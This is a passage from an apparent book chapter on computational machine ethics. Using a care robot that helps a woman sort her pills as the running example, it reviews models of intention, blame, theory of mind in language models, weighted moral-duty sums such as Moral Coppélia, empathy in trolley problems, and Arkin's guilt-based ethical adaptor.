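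- After one visit: (0.02 × 0.5) / (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.02) ≈ 0.34
- After the same thing on two visits: (0.02 × 0.5²) / (0.02 × 0.5² + 0.98 × 0.02²) ≈ 0.93

After one visit, the robot should still think the daughter probably did it by accident, but after two it would be almost sure that she did it on purpose. The second conclusion is only right if one accident does not make another more likely. If she has poor eyesight or misread the label, she might make the same mistake every time, and the robot would wrongly accuse her of malice. It should consider such explanations before it blames anyone.

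A person can act on purpose without intending every effect of the action. *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) proposes that an effect is intended if the person would not have chosen the same action with that effect removed from her plan. Otherwise, it is a side effect. A daughter who moved the tablet to make room for a new packet would have moved it whether or not this left the box wrong, so the error was a side effect. If she moved it to embarrass her mother, she intended the error, because she would have had no reason to move the tablet otherwise.

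The researchers combined this test with Bayesian inference about what a person wants and which norms she follows. They asked 100 people about 11 versions of the trolley problem, in which a man called Hank diverts the trolley towards strangers or towards his own brother. The participants judged whether this was permissible and whether Hank did it in order to kill. The model's predictions correlated at 0.97 with the average answers. The model has five adjustable parameters, which make it easier to fit the answers, but a version with three still reached 0.95. The stories told people exactly who was on each track and what Hank did, which a robot would have to find out for itself.

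Someone may deserve blame for harm she never intended. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define a degree of blame that allows for this. It compares what a person did with an alternative:

blame = δ × (N − extra cost) / N

Here δ is how much her action raised the probability of the harm, the extra cost is how much more the alternative would have cost her than what she did, and N determines how much that cost excuses her. If there are several alternatives, we use the one that gives the most blame. Suppose a carer sends the woman home without checking the box. The chance of a wrong dose is 0.5, and checking would have reduced it to 0.1, so δ is 0.4. If N is 10 and checking has an extra cost of 2, the carer's blame is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. If checking would have meant leaving another patient in danger, at an extra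 cost of 9, her blame falls to 0.04.

The carer may still be to blame even if she never thought the box might be wrong. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a doctor who prescribes a harmful drug because he was too lazy to read the warnings. They calculate his blame from the probability he should have assigned to the harm, not the one he did assign. A robot could judge itself the same way, so that being bad at predicting the results of a lie would not excuse it.

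Lack of control can also be an excuse. Martin and Cushman (2016) give the example of a woman who hits someone during a seizure. Her lack of control is evidence that she did not mean to hit them.

People can also act under pressure from others. Thespian checks for coercion by simulating what else the person who caused a harm could have done. In one scenario, a commander orders reluctant marksmen to shoot a prisoner. The marksmen would suffer if they did anything else, so the program classifies them as coerced. In its simulation, they would have been free not to shoot if the commander had acted differently, so it assigns the blame to the commander. This matches what people said about the scenario in earlier research.

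But Thespian counts any loss as coercion, however small. If the carer skipped the check because it would have made her slightly late for lunch, and her other options were no better, the program would excuse her. Thespian also assumes that people always foresee the results of their actions, so it cannot recognise an accident. The formula for blame handles both cases better because it considers how much the person would have lost by acting differently and what they could have known.

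### Asking a language model

A language model can suggest what the woman is thinking from an ordinary description of her, the box and the sigh, without a list of possible goals or a hand-written model of planning. In one early study described in *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4 solved about as many newly written false-belief tasks as six-year-old children do. In another, it understood irony and other non-literal remarks better than people did.

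The psychologist Tomer Ullman showed in 2023 that a small change to a false-belief test could make a language model fail it. In the standard task, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the reader should realise that she expects chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so that she could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 passed the original task but often still answered that she believed the transparent bag held chocolate. A robot with this weakness might infer that the woman had not seen her mistake, even though her pill box had a clear lid.

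Newer models handle such changes much better. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested models trained to reason before answering, including GPT-5, Claude and DeepSeek R1. They wrote new tasks on the same principles as Ullman's, in case the originals were in the models' training data. The reasoning models were consistently more robust to altered tasks and differently worded prompts. De Haan and colleagues think the models have become more reliable at finding the right answer without acquiring a new kind of theory of mind, but a robot mainly needs the reliability.

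Language models also do well on tests of emotional intelligence. In 2025, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro gave six models five standard tests, which ask, for instance, what someone in a described situation is probably feeling or should do. The models averaged 81%, whereas people had averaged 56%.

Language models have had more trouble with tasks closer to the pill-sorting dilemma. *TactfulToM* (2025) tested whether they understood white lies told in conversation to spare someone's feelings, and they did much worse than people. In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025), participants had to find out what someone knew and wanted, then use this to persuade them. People did better than OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, but it did better than people when the researchers told it the other person's preferences at the start. It seems to have struggled with what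 to ask, which a robot could partly overcome by routinely asking how the person feels. In a role-playing test described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), even strong models did worse than people, particularly at understanding false beliefs.

In 2024, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati asked language models how a human observer would interpret a robot's behaviour, for example whether it would make sense to the observer. The models did very well at first, but trivial or irrelevant changes to the context disrupted their answers. The study predates the reasoning models that de Haan and colleagues tested, so current models may well do better. All of these tests also supplied the facts in words, whereas a real robot would have to notice the clear lid before any model could reason about it.

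A robot could combine these methods by using a language model to list plausible explanations for a frown, then using Bayes' rule to weigh them as evidence comes in. That would reduce the risk of overlooking an explanation such as poor eyesight. It would also leave a record of the probabilities behind each decision, which would help if the robot later had to explain why it had offered a break.

### Legal limits on inferring emotion

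Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers inferences from biometric data, such as a person's face or voice. Under the Act's recitals, merely detecting a frown does not count as emotion recognition, but using the frown to infer an emotion does. Pain and fatigue do not count as emotions. So a robot tutor in a school could register that a pupil was frowning, and perhaps that she was tired, but could not use her frown to estimate how likely she was to be frustrated.

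The ban probably does not protect the woman practising with her pill box, because she is at home rather than at work or school. The Act still classes emotion recognition outside the ban as high-risk, and requires whoever uses such a system to tell the people exposed to it that it is in use. Her carer is at work, however, so a robot that listened for irritation in both their voices might be allowed to infer the woman's mood but not the carer's. A model that predicts emotions only from events, like Houlihan and colleagues', uses no biometric data and may fall outside the ban.

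## Models that weigh duty against emotion in moral dilemmas

Even if the robot knows the woman is probably frustrated, it still has to choose what to say to her. For each option, it could give each consideration a number, multiply it by a weight, and add up the results, then pick the option with the highest total. Two models show how this might work. Moral Coppélia, which researchers in Amsterdam developed between 2012 and 2014, adds up duties, self-interest and emotion. A 2015 model combines a measure of empathy with double effect, a traditional principle about harm.

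The researchers tried both models on the trolley problem. Most people accept pulling the switch but not pushing a man off a footbridge. One person dies and five survive in either case, so a model that only counts lives cannot reproduce the difference.

### Adding up medical duties

Pontier, Widdershoven and colleagues, in *Moral Coppélia*, start from four principles of medical ethics. In increasing order of importance, these are justice, beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and autonomy (respecting people's own decisions). The program treats each principle as a goal with a weight, called its ambition level. It also stores a belief about how far each action helps or hinders the goal. The morality of an action is the sum over all the goals:

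Morality(action) = Σ belief(action serves goal) × ambition(goal)

In *Toward machines that behave ethically better than humans do*, Pontier and Hoorn (2012) tested an early version on six cases that the ethicists Buchanan and Brock had analysed. In each case a patient refuses treatment, and a health worker must accept this or try again to change the patient's mind. Pontier and Hoorn left out justice and gave weights of 1 to autonomy, 0.74 to non-maleficence and 0.52 to beneficence. Beliefs ranged from −1 to 1.

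One patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, because he has an irrational fear of medicine. Trying again has a value of −0.5 for autonomy and 1 for each of the other duties:

1 × (−0.5) + 0.74 × 1 + 0.52 × 1 = 0.76

Accepting the refusal has a value of 0.5 for autonomy, because his decision is only partly autonomous, and −1 for the other two, for a weighted total of −0.76. The model therefore recommends trying again, as the ethicists did. The table gives all six results, recalculated from the published weights. Some differ by a few hundredths from the scores Pontier and Hoorn printed.

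| What the patient refuses, and why | Ethicists' answer | Score for trying again | Score for accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A life-saving antibiotic, out of irrational fear | Try again | 0.76 | −0.76 |
| The same antibiotic, because of long-standing religious beliefs | Accept | 0.76 | −0.26, or 1.74 with a bonus |
| An antibiotic against mild complications, because of religious beliefs | Accept | 0.13 | 0.37, or 2.37 with a bonus |
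| A drug that only eases symptoms, because of false rumours | Accept | −0.24 | 0.24 |
| Chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he is convinced he has no cancer | Try again | 0.13 | −0.13 |
| Simple surgery on a facial growth, because he thinks he is fated to be an outcast | Try again | 0.02 | −0.02 |

The plain sum gets the second case wrong, so Pontier and Hoorn added a rule that gives 2 extra points to any action with the maximum value for autonomy. With this rule, the model agrees with the ethicists in all six cases.

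### Two kinds of autonomy

The later version splits autonomy in two. Negative autonomy is freedom from interference by others, and positive autonomy is the ability to make a meaningful choice of one's own. Each variable runs from 0 to 1:

- Autonomy = positive autonomy × negative autonomy
- Positive autonomy = information × cognitive functioning × reflection
- Negative autonomy = a weighted sum of privacy, mental integrity and physical integrity

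Pontier and colleagues multiply the parts of positive autonomy because a person needs all of them. Thinking clearly cannot make up for knowing nothing about the consequences of a decision. They add the parts of negative autonomy because a loss of privacy still leaves a person's body and mind intact.

The formulas give the pill-sorting robot a reason not to deceive the woman. Suppose her cognitive functioning is 0.8, her reflection 0.9 and her negative autonomy 0.9. If she knows the truth about her box, information is 1 and her autonomy is 1 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.65. If false praise reduces information to 0.5, her autonomy falls to 0.32. The robot has then halved her ability to decide for herself whether to keep practising, even though it has not restricted her.

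Multiplying the scores can also understate a person's autonomy. Someone who scores 0.8 on all three parts of positive autonomy gets only 0.51 overall, although most people would consider her quite capable of running her own life. A robot that took this score literally might overrule her too readily.

Positive autonomy resembles beneficence, since people who think a decision through often make healthier choices. Pontier and colleagues distinguish the two because reflection can also lead someone to accept a risk for the sake of another value, as when a Jehovah's Witness refuses a blood transfusion.

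The two kinds of autonomy can conflict over time. Suppose an addicted man has full negative autonomy but a positive autonomy of 0.3, for a total of 0.3. A compulsory stay in a clinic halves his negative autonomy, and the total falls to 0.15. If the treatment then raises his positive autonomy to 0.8 and he goes home, the total rises to 0.8. The model will therefore recommend the clinic if it scores the next year but not if it scores only the next week, and somebody has to choose the period.

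*Robots That Stimulate Autonomy* reports that the model matched the judge's decision in a number of Dutch court cases about medical treatment. Pontier and colleagues explain that in some of these cases, long-term positive autonomy mattered more than short-term negative autonomy and seemed to justify coercion. A care robot has no judge to authorise coercion, and even persistent nagging about a pill box restricts someone's negative autonomy a little.

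### How emotion enters the decision

Moral Coppélia is part of a larger system called Silicon Coppélia, which models how an agent responds emotionally to the person it is dealing with. The agent observes the person's features and develops a degree of both involvement and distance. It also calculates the expected utility of each action for its own goals. *Silicon Coppélia and the Formalization of the Affective Process* (Hoorn, Baier and colleagues, 2023) gives a full formalisation of the system, published after 20 years of testing. In this version, the agent appraises the person's features in domains that include ethics, compares them with its own goals and concerns, and arrives at a level of engagement and an intention to work with the person.

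For moral dilemmas, Pontier and colleagues added a variable for how an action is likely to change the agent's own emotional state. The agent has a belief about how much of each emotion an action will cause. It mixes this with what it feels already:

expected emotion = (1 − β) × believed emotion + β × current emotion

Here β is the share of the current emotion that persists. If the robot has a guilt level of 0.2, predicts that false praise will cause guilt of 0.8 and has a β of 0.25, its expected guilt is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65. The program compares each expected emotion with its target level and subtracts the weighted gaps from 1 to get an emotional score. If guilt is the only emotion and its target is zero, false praise scores 1 − 0.65 = 0.35. Telling the truth, which the robot predicts will cause no guilt, scores 1 − 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.95.

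The score measures how the robot's own state will change, and the woman's distress has no direct effect on it. If the robot expected her distress to upset it, it could improve its score either by comforting her or by leaving the room. Only its duties and other goals would give it a reason to stay.

The program adds the three parts together to rank the actions:

satisfaction = w_mor × morality + w_eu × expected utility + w_emo × emotional score

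### The switch and the footbridge

Pontier and colleagues used this sum to explain why people treat the two trolley cases differently. The cases are logically identical to their moral reasoner, so any difference has to come from emotion. In an example with invented numbers, morality has a weight of 0.4, utility 0.2 and emotion 0.4. Saving five people by an action that kills one has a morality of 0.6, refraining has 0.4, and both options benefit the agent equally.

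| Case | Option | Morality | Utility | Emotion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Pull it | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.54 |
| Switch | Refrain | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.46 |
| Footbridge | Push the man | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.38 |
| Footbridge | Refrain | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.50 |

For example, the total for pushing is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.38. The agent acts at the switch and refrains on the footbridge, as most people say they would.

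The second verdict, on the footbridge, depends on the weights. Pushing scores 0.2 higher on morality and 0.5 lower on emotion, so it wins only if 0.2 × w_mor is greater than 0.5 × w_emo, or when the moral weight is more than 2.5 times the emotional weight. With weights of 0.6 for morality and 0.2 for emotion, pushing would win by 0.48 to 0.46.

So in this example, an agent that cares more about morality is more willing to push a man to his death. That is an odd result unless one thinks that pushing him is right and that only squeamishness stops people from doing it. Many people think instead that pushing him is wrong, and that they are horrified because it is wrong.

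Pontier and colleagues attribute the emotional difference to distance, because the man on the footbridge is close by and the people on the tracks are far away. They compare the cases to a nurse who might attend to five patients who need feeding rather than one who needs the toilet, but not if the one is her own little girl. This example is about kinship more than distance, and most hospitals would not want a nurse to put her own child ahead of five other patients.

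The evidence on distance is mixed. Alfeo, Curci and Lanciano (2026), in *The closer you are, the more it hurts*, showed people interactive videos of the footbridge dilemma. One of their studies changed only the visible distance and kept the action the same. Large differences in perceived distance affected people's choices, but small ones did not. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* gave people a dilemma with real consequences, and physical proximity had no significant effect on what they did. Physical force may be a better explanation. Eötvös Loránd University's *Would you sacrifice a human to save five others* reports that more than 27,000 people in 45 countries found it much less acceptable to sacrifice someone when they had to use their own strength.

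### Predicting criminal choices

In the most demanding test of Moral Coppélia, Pontier and colleagues asked 153 people how likely they would be to make a criminal choice in four scenarios. They also rated how risky the crime seemed and how bad they would feel about it, and took a personality test. One dimension of that test, honesty-humility, covers sincerity, modesty and an aversion to taking advantage of others.

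Pontier and colleagues created an agent for each participant. The person's honesty-humility determined the weight of morality, and the rest of the weight went to perceived risk and expected emotion. They tuned the model on half of the participants and used it to predict the choices of the other half. The full model predicted those choices better than versions with only the moral, rational or emotional part. They call the error "relatively low" but give no figure.

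This comparison works as an ablation and suggests that each part adds something. But people who rate a crime as risky and upsetting are also likely to say they would not commit it, however they reach that decision. The test also relied on what people said they would do, and some may have misjudged themselves or been unwilling to admit the truth.

### Double effect and empathy

Under a common version of the principle of double effect, an act with both a good and a bad effect is permissible if it is not wrong in itself, the agent intends only the good effect, the bad effect is not the means to the good one, and the good is important enough to justify the bad. In the switch case, the death of the person on the side track is a side effect, because the five would survive even if that track were empty. In the footbridge case, the man's body stops the trolley, so harming him is the means of saving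 the five.

The same distinction applies to the pill box. If the robot falsely tells the woman that she has filled it correctly, she keeps practising because of her false belief. If the robot suggests a short break before it corrects her, she may believe something false for ten minutes, but the break would refresh her just as well if she already knew about the mistake. Double effect therefore counts against the false praise much more than against the break.

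Wilson and Scheutz (2015), in *A Model of Empathy to Shape Trolley Problem Moral Judgements*, turned the principle into a calculation and then added empathy:

1. The model describes the scene in simple statements, such as alive(one person), and lists actions and events, such as throws(self, switch) and hits(trolley, one person).
2. Each statement has a utility, which represents how good or bad it is for the statement to be true.
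3. If a harm is a means to saving the five, a multiplier makes it count for more.
4. The model combines the utilities into a score for each option, called its moral expectation. An action should be permissible if it scores higher than doing nothing.
5. Empathy for a person changes the weight of statements about that person. It is the product of cognitive empathy, emotional empathy (how connected the agent is to the person) and prosocial concern.

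In a simplified version with invented numbers, each death counts as −1, and the multiplier for a death used as a means is 6. At the switch, acting scores −1 and doing nothing scores −5, so acting is permissible. On the footbridge, the man's death is a means, so pushing him scores −6, which is worse than the −5 for doing nothing.

Now suppose the agent knows the person on the side track. For simplicity, only this person's death changes in weight, to 1 plus ten times the agent's empathy. For a stranger, with cognitive empathy of 0.9, emotional empathy of 0.2 and prosocial concern of 0.8, empathy is 0.144 and the death counts as −2.44, so the agent should still pull the switch. For a brother, emotional empathy might be 0.9, which raises empathy to 0.648 and makes his death count as −7.48, so pulling the switch is now worse than letting five people die.

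The model multiplies three parts to calculate empathy, so empathy is zero if any part is zero. The model therefore depends on theory of mind, because a robot with no cognitive empathy for the woman would give her no extra weight, however much concern its designers had built in.

Wilson and Scheutz first tested the model without empathy on six variants of the trolley problem. Its scores correlated at 0.949 with how permissible people found each action. In the one borderline variant, where 48% of people were in favour, the model scored acting and doing nothing about equally. It also matched people's judgments in the clear cases, though six variants is a small sample.

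They then added empathy and compared the model with a study in which the person on the side track varied in age and in how closely related they were to the participant. In the model, relatedness determined emotional empathy, age determined prosocial concern, and cognitive empathy stayed constant. The correlation between the model's results and the study's was 0.85. Whenever the model rated pulling the switch as worse than doing nothing, fewer than half of the participants said they would pull it.

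In another study, the person on the side track belonged to the participants' own group, and the five others belonged to a wider group. Participants could also sacrifice themselves to save all six. The model correctly predicted that the fewest participants would choose to kill the member of their own group. Wilson and Scheutz had not checked how the model handles three options without empathy, so its success here is harder to interpret.

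People had to give the model descriptions of each scene. Wilson and Scheutz were developing a simulation to identify which harms were means to an end, and in early tests it succeeded for the switch dilemma.

### Why a sum of duties is not a prohibition

In both models, enough good can outweigh any harm. With the invented multiplier of 6, pushing the man is wrong if it saves five people but permissible if it saves seven. *MoralityGym* (2026), a benchmark of ranked norms, describes deontological reasoning as following moral rules and duties whatever the outcome. By that definition, neither model contains a duty not to kill, only a heavy weight against killing.

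Pontier and Hoorn would not consider this a mistake. They use duties to estimate total utility because working out every consequence for everyone would take too much computation. They also suggest that if people did not think it wrong to kill one person to save more people, killing would become more acceptable elsewhere and total utility would probably fall. But their formula does not include this long-term effect unless somebody enters it by hand.

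The problem also arises in Pontier and Hoorn's own medical cases. Let a, n and b be the weights for autonomy, non-maleficence and beneficence. For the weighted sum to favour accepting the religious refusal of a life-saving antibiotic, a − n − b must be greater than −0.5a + n + b, which means that n + b must be less than 0.75a. For it to favour challenging the man who denies that he has cancer, n + b must be greater than a. No positive weights satisfy both conditions, so given how they described the cases, tuning the weights could not have removed the need for the special rule.

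The rule also creates an abrupt boundary. If a program rates the autonomy of accepting the religious patient's refusal at 1, accepting gets the bonus and scores 1.74, above the alternative's 0.76. At a rating of 0.99, accepting gets no bonus and its score falls to −0.27, so the alternative wins. Pontier and Hoorn wonder whether a patient's religious leader might be pressuring him, so a rating slightly below 1 is quite possible.

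Strict ranking avoids trade-offs. *CORDA* (2026), a benchmark for language models, includes a footbridge prompt in which the highest rule forbids direct physical harm to humans and a lower one requires minimising the total number harmed. A model that follows this ranking must refuse to push the man, even to save five thousand people. Many would find that too rigid, and some philosophers think that a prohibition on killing gives way when the stakes are high enough. A weighted sum that multiplies the prohibition by a very large number comes close to their view.

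A robot could combine the two approaches by first removing any option that a firm norm forbids and then using weights to choose among the rest. The pill-sorting robot would rule out false praise because of the norm against deceiving the woman about her medicine. It would then use the weights to decide whether to correct her at once or after a break, where some trade-off between her comfort and her time is reasonable.

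### What a good fit can prove

The six medical cases constrain the weights only very loosely. With the bonus for full autonomy in place, any set of weights reproduces all six verdicts if autonomy is 1, beneficence is between 0.5 and 1, and non-maleficence and beneficence add up to more than 1 but less than 1.75. Weights of 0.3 for non-maleficence and 0.8 for beneficence reproduce the verdicts as well as the published ones, although they rank doing good above avoiding harm. So the cases do not support the claim, which Pontier and Hoorn took from earlier work in medical ethics, that avoiding harm matters more.

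The model's treatment of the trolley problem has the same weakness. In the worked example, the footbridge verdict came from an emotional score of 0.1 for pushing, and nothing in the formula explains that value. Someone who believed in double effect could get the same verdicts by lowering the morality score for pushing and leaving emotion out. The two explanations would make different predictions if the agent could drop the man onto the tracks through a trapdoor, by remote control from far away. His death would still be a means, so Wilson and Scheutz's multiplier would still apply, but on Pontier and colleagues' account, the distance should make the agent more willing to act.

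Wilson and Scheutz's basic model does not include physical force, although they planned to add it. The result from 45 countries suggests that the model needs it.

A rival model has no separate emotional process. Cohen and Quinlan (2025), in *Why moral judgments change across variations of trolley-like problems*, assume people compare how much they value the two individuals or groups. To measure these values independently, the researchers ask people to rate hundreds of people, animals and things against a chimpanzee, which is set at 1,000. Values vary from moment to moment, so the model repeatedly draws a value for each side and moves a step towards saving the side with the higher value. The process ends in a decision once the model has moved far enough in one direction.

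Cohen and Quinlan add a bias towards inaction to their model to explain the footbridge dilemma. They compare the decision to a race between the person who is safe and the people in danger, in which the losers die. A bias can give the safe person a head start or make them run faster. In three experiments, the model accounted for how people's choices shifted between versions of the dilemma. Because it also predicts how long people take to decide, it is easier to prove wrong than a model that predicts only their choices.

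A preference for doing nothing can also be mistaken for respect for a norm. Gawronski and Ng, in *Beyond Trolleyology*, review a model that separately measures sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to norms, and a general preference for inaction. Someone who refuses to push the man might have a strong sense of duty or just prefer not to act. In the pill-sorting case, a robot with that preference would say nothing about the misplaced tablet, and its silence would not be dutiful.

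Evidence on the role of emotion is mixed. In *More than a feeling*, Horne and Powell asked people to report their emotions after reading the switch and footbridge dilemmas. The dilemmas produced stronger emotions than a non-moral problem, but these emotions did not predict people's judgements. Alfeo and colleagues, however, found that counterfactual emotions, which concern how a person would have felt after choosing differently, were important. This finding fits Moral Coppélia better, since the program compares the emotions it predicts for each option and gives no separate weight to its current level of simulated distress.

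Empathy for the victim may also be the wrong emotion to model. In four experiments by Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014), people's aversion to performing an action was a better predictor of how strongly they condemned it than their feelings about the victim's suffering. In a fifth, both were strong, independent predictors. Wilson and Scheutz's model does not include this aversion. In their main test, what they call empathy depended entirely on kinship and age, so it could also be a belief that people owe more to their families. They acknowledge that they need more evidence that empathy is responsible for the effect.

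Both projects partly answered these doubts. Pontier and colleagues predicted the choices of people whose data they had not used for tuning, and Wilson and Scheutz applied their model to a new study about group membership. Such tests make it less likely that a model fits only because it has enough adjustable numbers, but they do not show that those numbers are labelled correctly.

### Whose judgement a robot should match

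A model that predicted human judgement perfectly would reproduce the faults in that judgement. People in the studies that Wilson and Scheutz used were less willing to sacrifice relatives and members of their own group. This partiality may be forgivable in a brother, but a hospital robot that gave its owner's relatives priority would be corrupt. The criminal study is a clearer example, because a robot that imitated its participants perfectly would sometimes choose the crime.

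Pontier and Hoorn say that human behaviour is far from morally ideal and that people are not very good at making impartial decisions, so they compared their program with ethicists rather than the public. They suspect that most lay people would question a patient's refusal of life-saving medicine even when the ethicists would accept it. Experts can also be wrong, and Pontier and Hoorn note that doctors disagree about how to interpret and rank the same values.

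The program's recommendations can also conflict with the law. A fully autonomous request for euthanasia would have the same values in the program as the religious refusal of an antibiotic, since in both cases the patient chooses freely and dies. The program would therefore recommend granting the request, although active euthanasia is illegal in many countries. It cannot distinguish between letting a patient die and ending his life unless a designer adds a rule about killing.

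Trolley judgements also may not be the right thing for a model to match. Bauman, McGraw and colleagues (2014) worry that decisions in such unusual situations may not reflect people's moral thinking in general. In the real dilemma in *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, people's answers to hypothetical cases predicted their behaviour only moderately. When they faced the same choice again, about a third switched, mostly to spread the harm more equally. Neither model stores who was harmed last time. A robot that looked after several patients would need to, or it might keep the same person waiting every day.

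A model of flawed human judgement can still be useful if the robot applies it to other people. The robot might use it to predict that the woman's daughter would rather tell a comforting lie than see her mother upset. It could then explain to the daughter why it will tell the truth, without giving her preference any weight in its own decision.

For the robot's own decisions, Pontier and Hoorn recommend different designs for different jobs. A program that advises doctors should follow a strict ethical code, and its moral reasoning should always determine its decisions. A companion robot could give morality somewhat less weight, partly because morally perfect characters can be boring. The pill-sorting robot is a companion that gives advice about medicine, so both recommendations apply. It could be playful about when to take a break, but it should be strict about which compartment a tablet belongs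 in.

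## Using guilt to restrict actions, and emotion to choose between ethical theories

In Moral Coppélia, expected guilt counts against an option, but a large enough benefit can outweigh it. Arkin and Ulam (2009), in *An ethical adaptor*, instead used guilt to restrict what a robot may do. After causing unexpected harm, the robot loses permission for some actions, and no benefit can restore it. They designed the method for military robots but thought it would also suit eldercare and might extend to compassion and empathy.

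Ten years later, Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner proposed that moral emotions should determine which ethical theory a robot follows. One of their test cases was the pill box.

### The ethical adaptor

*Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2016) describes the adaptor as a companion to a program called the ethical governor. The governor checks each attack beforehand and blocks it if it would break the laws of war. In one simulation, a drone found enemy soldiers in an area where it had permission to fire, but they were at a funeral. The governor stopped the attack because it counted the cemetery as a protected cultural landmark. The adaptor deals with attacks that the governor allowed but that then went wrong.

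The robot's guilt value rises if operators or friendly forces criticise its conduct, or if it finds that it underestimated the damage. Before firing, it estimates how many people and buildings it will harm. Afterwards, it compares this estimate with what it and any ground forces can see, and guilt rises if the damage exceeds the estimate by more than a set margin. The margin can be zero, so that a single unexpected civilian death is enough.

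An attack that kills exactly as many civilians as the robot predicted therefore causes no guilt unless somebody complains. Arkin and colleagues meant guilt to respond only to unintended effects, and relied on the governor to handle expected harm. Adam and colleagues' definition of remorse requires surprise, so it excludes foreseen harm in much the same way.

To calculate how much guilt to add, Arkin and colleagues adapted a statistical model of when people feel guilty, by Smits and De Boeck:

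logit(Pᵢⱼ) = aⱼ(βⱼ − θᵢ), where βⱼ = Σₖ σₖβⱼₖ + τ

Here P is the probability that person i feels guilty in situation j, and logit(P) means ln(P / (1 − P)). The situation's power to induce guilt, β, is a weighted sum of its components plus a constant, τ. The person has a guilt threshold, θ, and the situation has a weight, a. When a is 1, the probability is 0.5 if β equals θ and about 0.73 if β is greater than θ by 1.

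The adaptor drops the logit and uses the right-hand side as an amount of guilt:

Guiltᵢⱼ = aⱼ(βⱼ − θᵢ)

This calculation has much the same form as OCC's intensity rule. Because the result is no longer a probability, it has no upper limit, so one bad enough event can use up the robot's whole allowance.

### Two attacks in simulation

Arkin and colleagues tested the adaptor on a simulated unmanned helicopter with guided bombs, Hellfire missiles and a chain gun. Each type of weapon had its own guilt threshold, lowest for the most destructive, and the maximum guilt was 100. The helicopter bombed an enemy unit. No civilian harm was expected, but the bomb killed two civilians and badly damaged a building.

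| What the robot counts | Weight | Amount | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly casualties | ∞ | 0 | 0 |
| Civilian casualties | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Civilian casualties beyond what the target's importance justified | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Structural damage beyond what the target's importance justified | 25 | 1 | 25 |

The last two amounts are steps of misjudgement, not people or buildings. With the threshold and the constant at zero and a weight of 0.75 for a mission of medium importance, the result is:

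Guilt = 0.75 × (0 + 2 + 50 + 25) = 57.75

This was above the threshold for bombs, so the adaptor switched them off. The helicopter attacked its next target with missiles and again killed more civilians than it had predicted. Guilt reached the maximum, and the adaptor disabled every weapon. The helicopter could still do reconnaissance, but it could not fire again until it came back for a review or an operator overrode the adaptor. Arkin and colleagues wanted operators who override it to take explicit responsibility and accept an outside review.

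The two deaths themselves contributed only 1.5 of the 57.75 points, while misjudging them contributed 37.5 and the building 18.75. Arkin and colleagues stress that these weights are arbitrary placeholders. A more lasting objection is to the formula's structure, which lets importance reduce guilt twice. An important target justifies more damage before the last two rows add any guilt, and an important mission also lowers the weight a. If a had been 0.5, the value for a high-priority mission, the same attack would have produced a guilt of only 38.5.

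The simulation shows that the mechanism works as designed, but because its numbers are invented, it cannot show that the mechanism would save lives. The helicopter's damage estimates were wrong twice, and the adaptor did nothing to improve them. Losing its bombs limited how destructive the helicopter's next mistake could be, but did not make a mistake less likely. Arkin and colleagues planned a review after each mission that could add new prohibitions, but they had not yet implemented it.

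In a care robot, guilt could restrict permissions instead of weapons. Suppose the robot is allowed to put off correcting the woman until after a break, and she leaves during the break with the wrong tablet in her box. Guilt could then remove its permission to delay corrections, and more guilt might stop it from advising her about tablets at all. A drone that stops firing is at least safer for civilians, but the wrong tablet would stay in the box if the robot only stopped giving advice, so the final step would have to be calling the carer.

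The adaptor's guilt never falls during a mission, whereas the remorse in Steunebrink and colleagues' model fades within minutes. Permanent guilt is reasonable for a flight of a few hours. But a care robot that worked for years would accumulate small errors until it lost every permission, unless somebody regularly reviewed and reset its guilt value.

### Letting empathy choose the theory

The 2019 plan by Arkin and colleagues uses the same formula for empathy:

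Empathy(i, j) = aⱼ(βⱼ − θᵢ)

The components of β now include appraisals of the situation, the relevant norms and the other person. The weight a, between 0 and 1, depends on how much the situation calls for empathy.

Suppose the robot scores each component from 0 to 10. The woman's distress scores 6, with a weight of 0.5. The norm of supporting a learner scores 8, with a weight of 0.3, and her effort scores 5, with a weight of 0.2. If τ is zero, β is 3 + 2.4 + 1 = 6.4. With a threshold of 2 and a situation weight of 0.8, empathy is 0.8 × (6.4 − 2) = 3.52. If she were calm, with a distress score of 1, empathy would be 1.52.

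Arkin and colleagues wanted values like these to settle disagreements between three ethical theories. Utilitarianism aims at the greatest overall good, so it could favour false praise if the praise kept the woman in training and somebody else checked her box. Kant's theory treats the duty not to lie as absolute. W. D. Ross held that people have several duties, and that a more important duty can override a less important one.

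The plan does not specify which emotion should favour which theory. It is also unclear whose emotions would count, because Arkin and colleagues refer sometimes to the robot's simulated state and sometimes to the feelings of the people involved. A designer might make the robot follow utilitarianism when its empathy is above 3 and Kantian ethics otherwise. The robot in the example would then consider lying to the woman when she was frustrated, but not when she was calm.

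Such a robot would probably not be following either theory. Kant's duty of honesty does not lapse when somebody is upset. In effect, the robot would be following a theory of its own, in which enough distress overrides honesty, and its designer would have to defend that theory on its merits. The robot would also encourage displays of distress, since a learner who noticed that sighing earned her praise would soon sigh more.

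Arkin and colleagues could reply that philosophers have not agreed on one correct theory, and that people decide differently as circumstances change. They were not trying to prove any theory right. They proposed to judge the robot by whether ethics experts would endorse its choices, or by whether it chose as ordinary people do. This gives the project a measurable goal. But it also makes the theories tools for predicting human verdicts, which researchers could get by asking people directly.

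### The architecture of 2022

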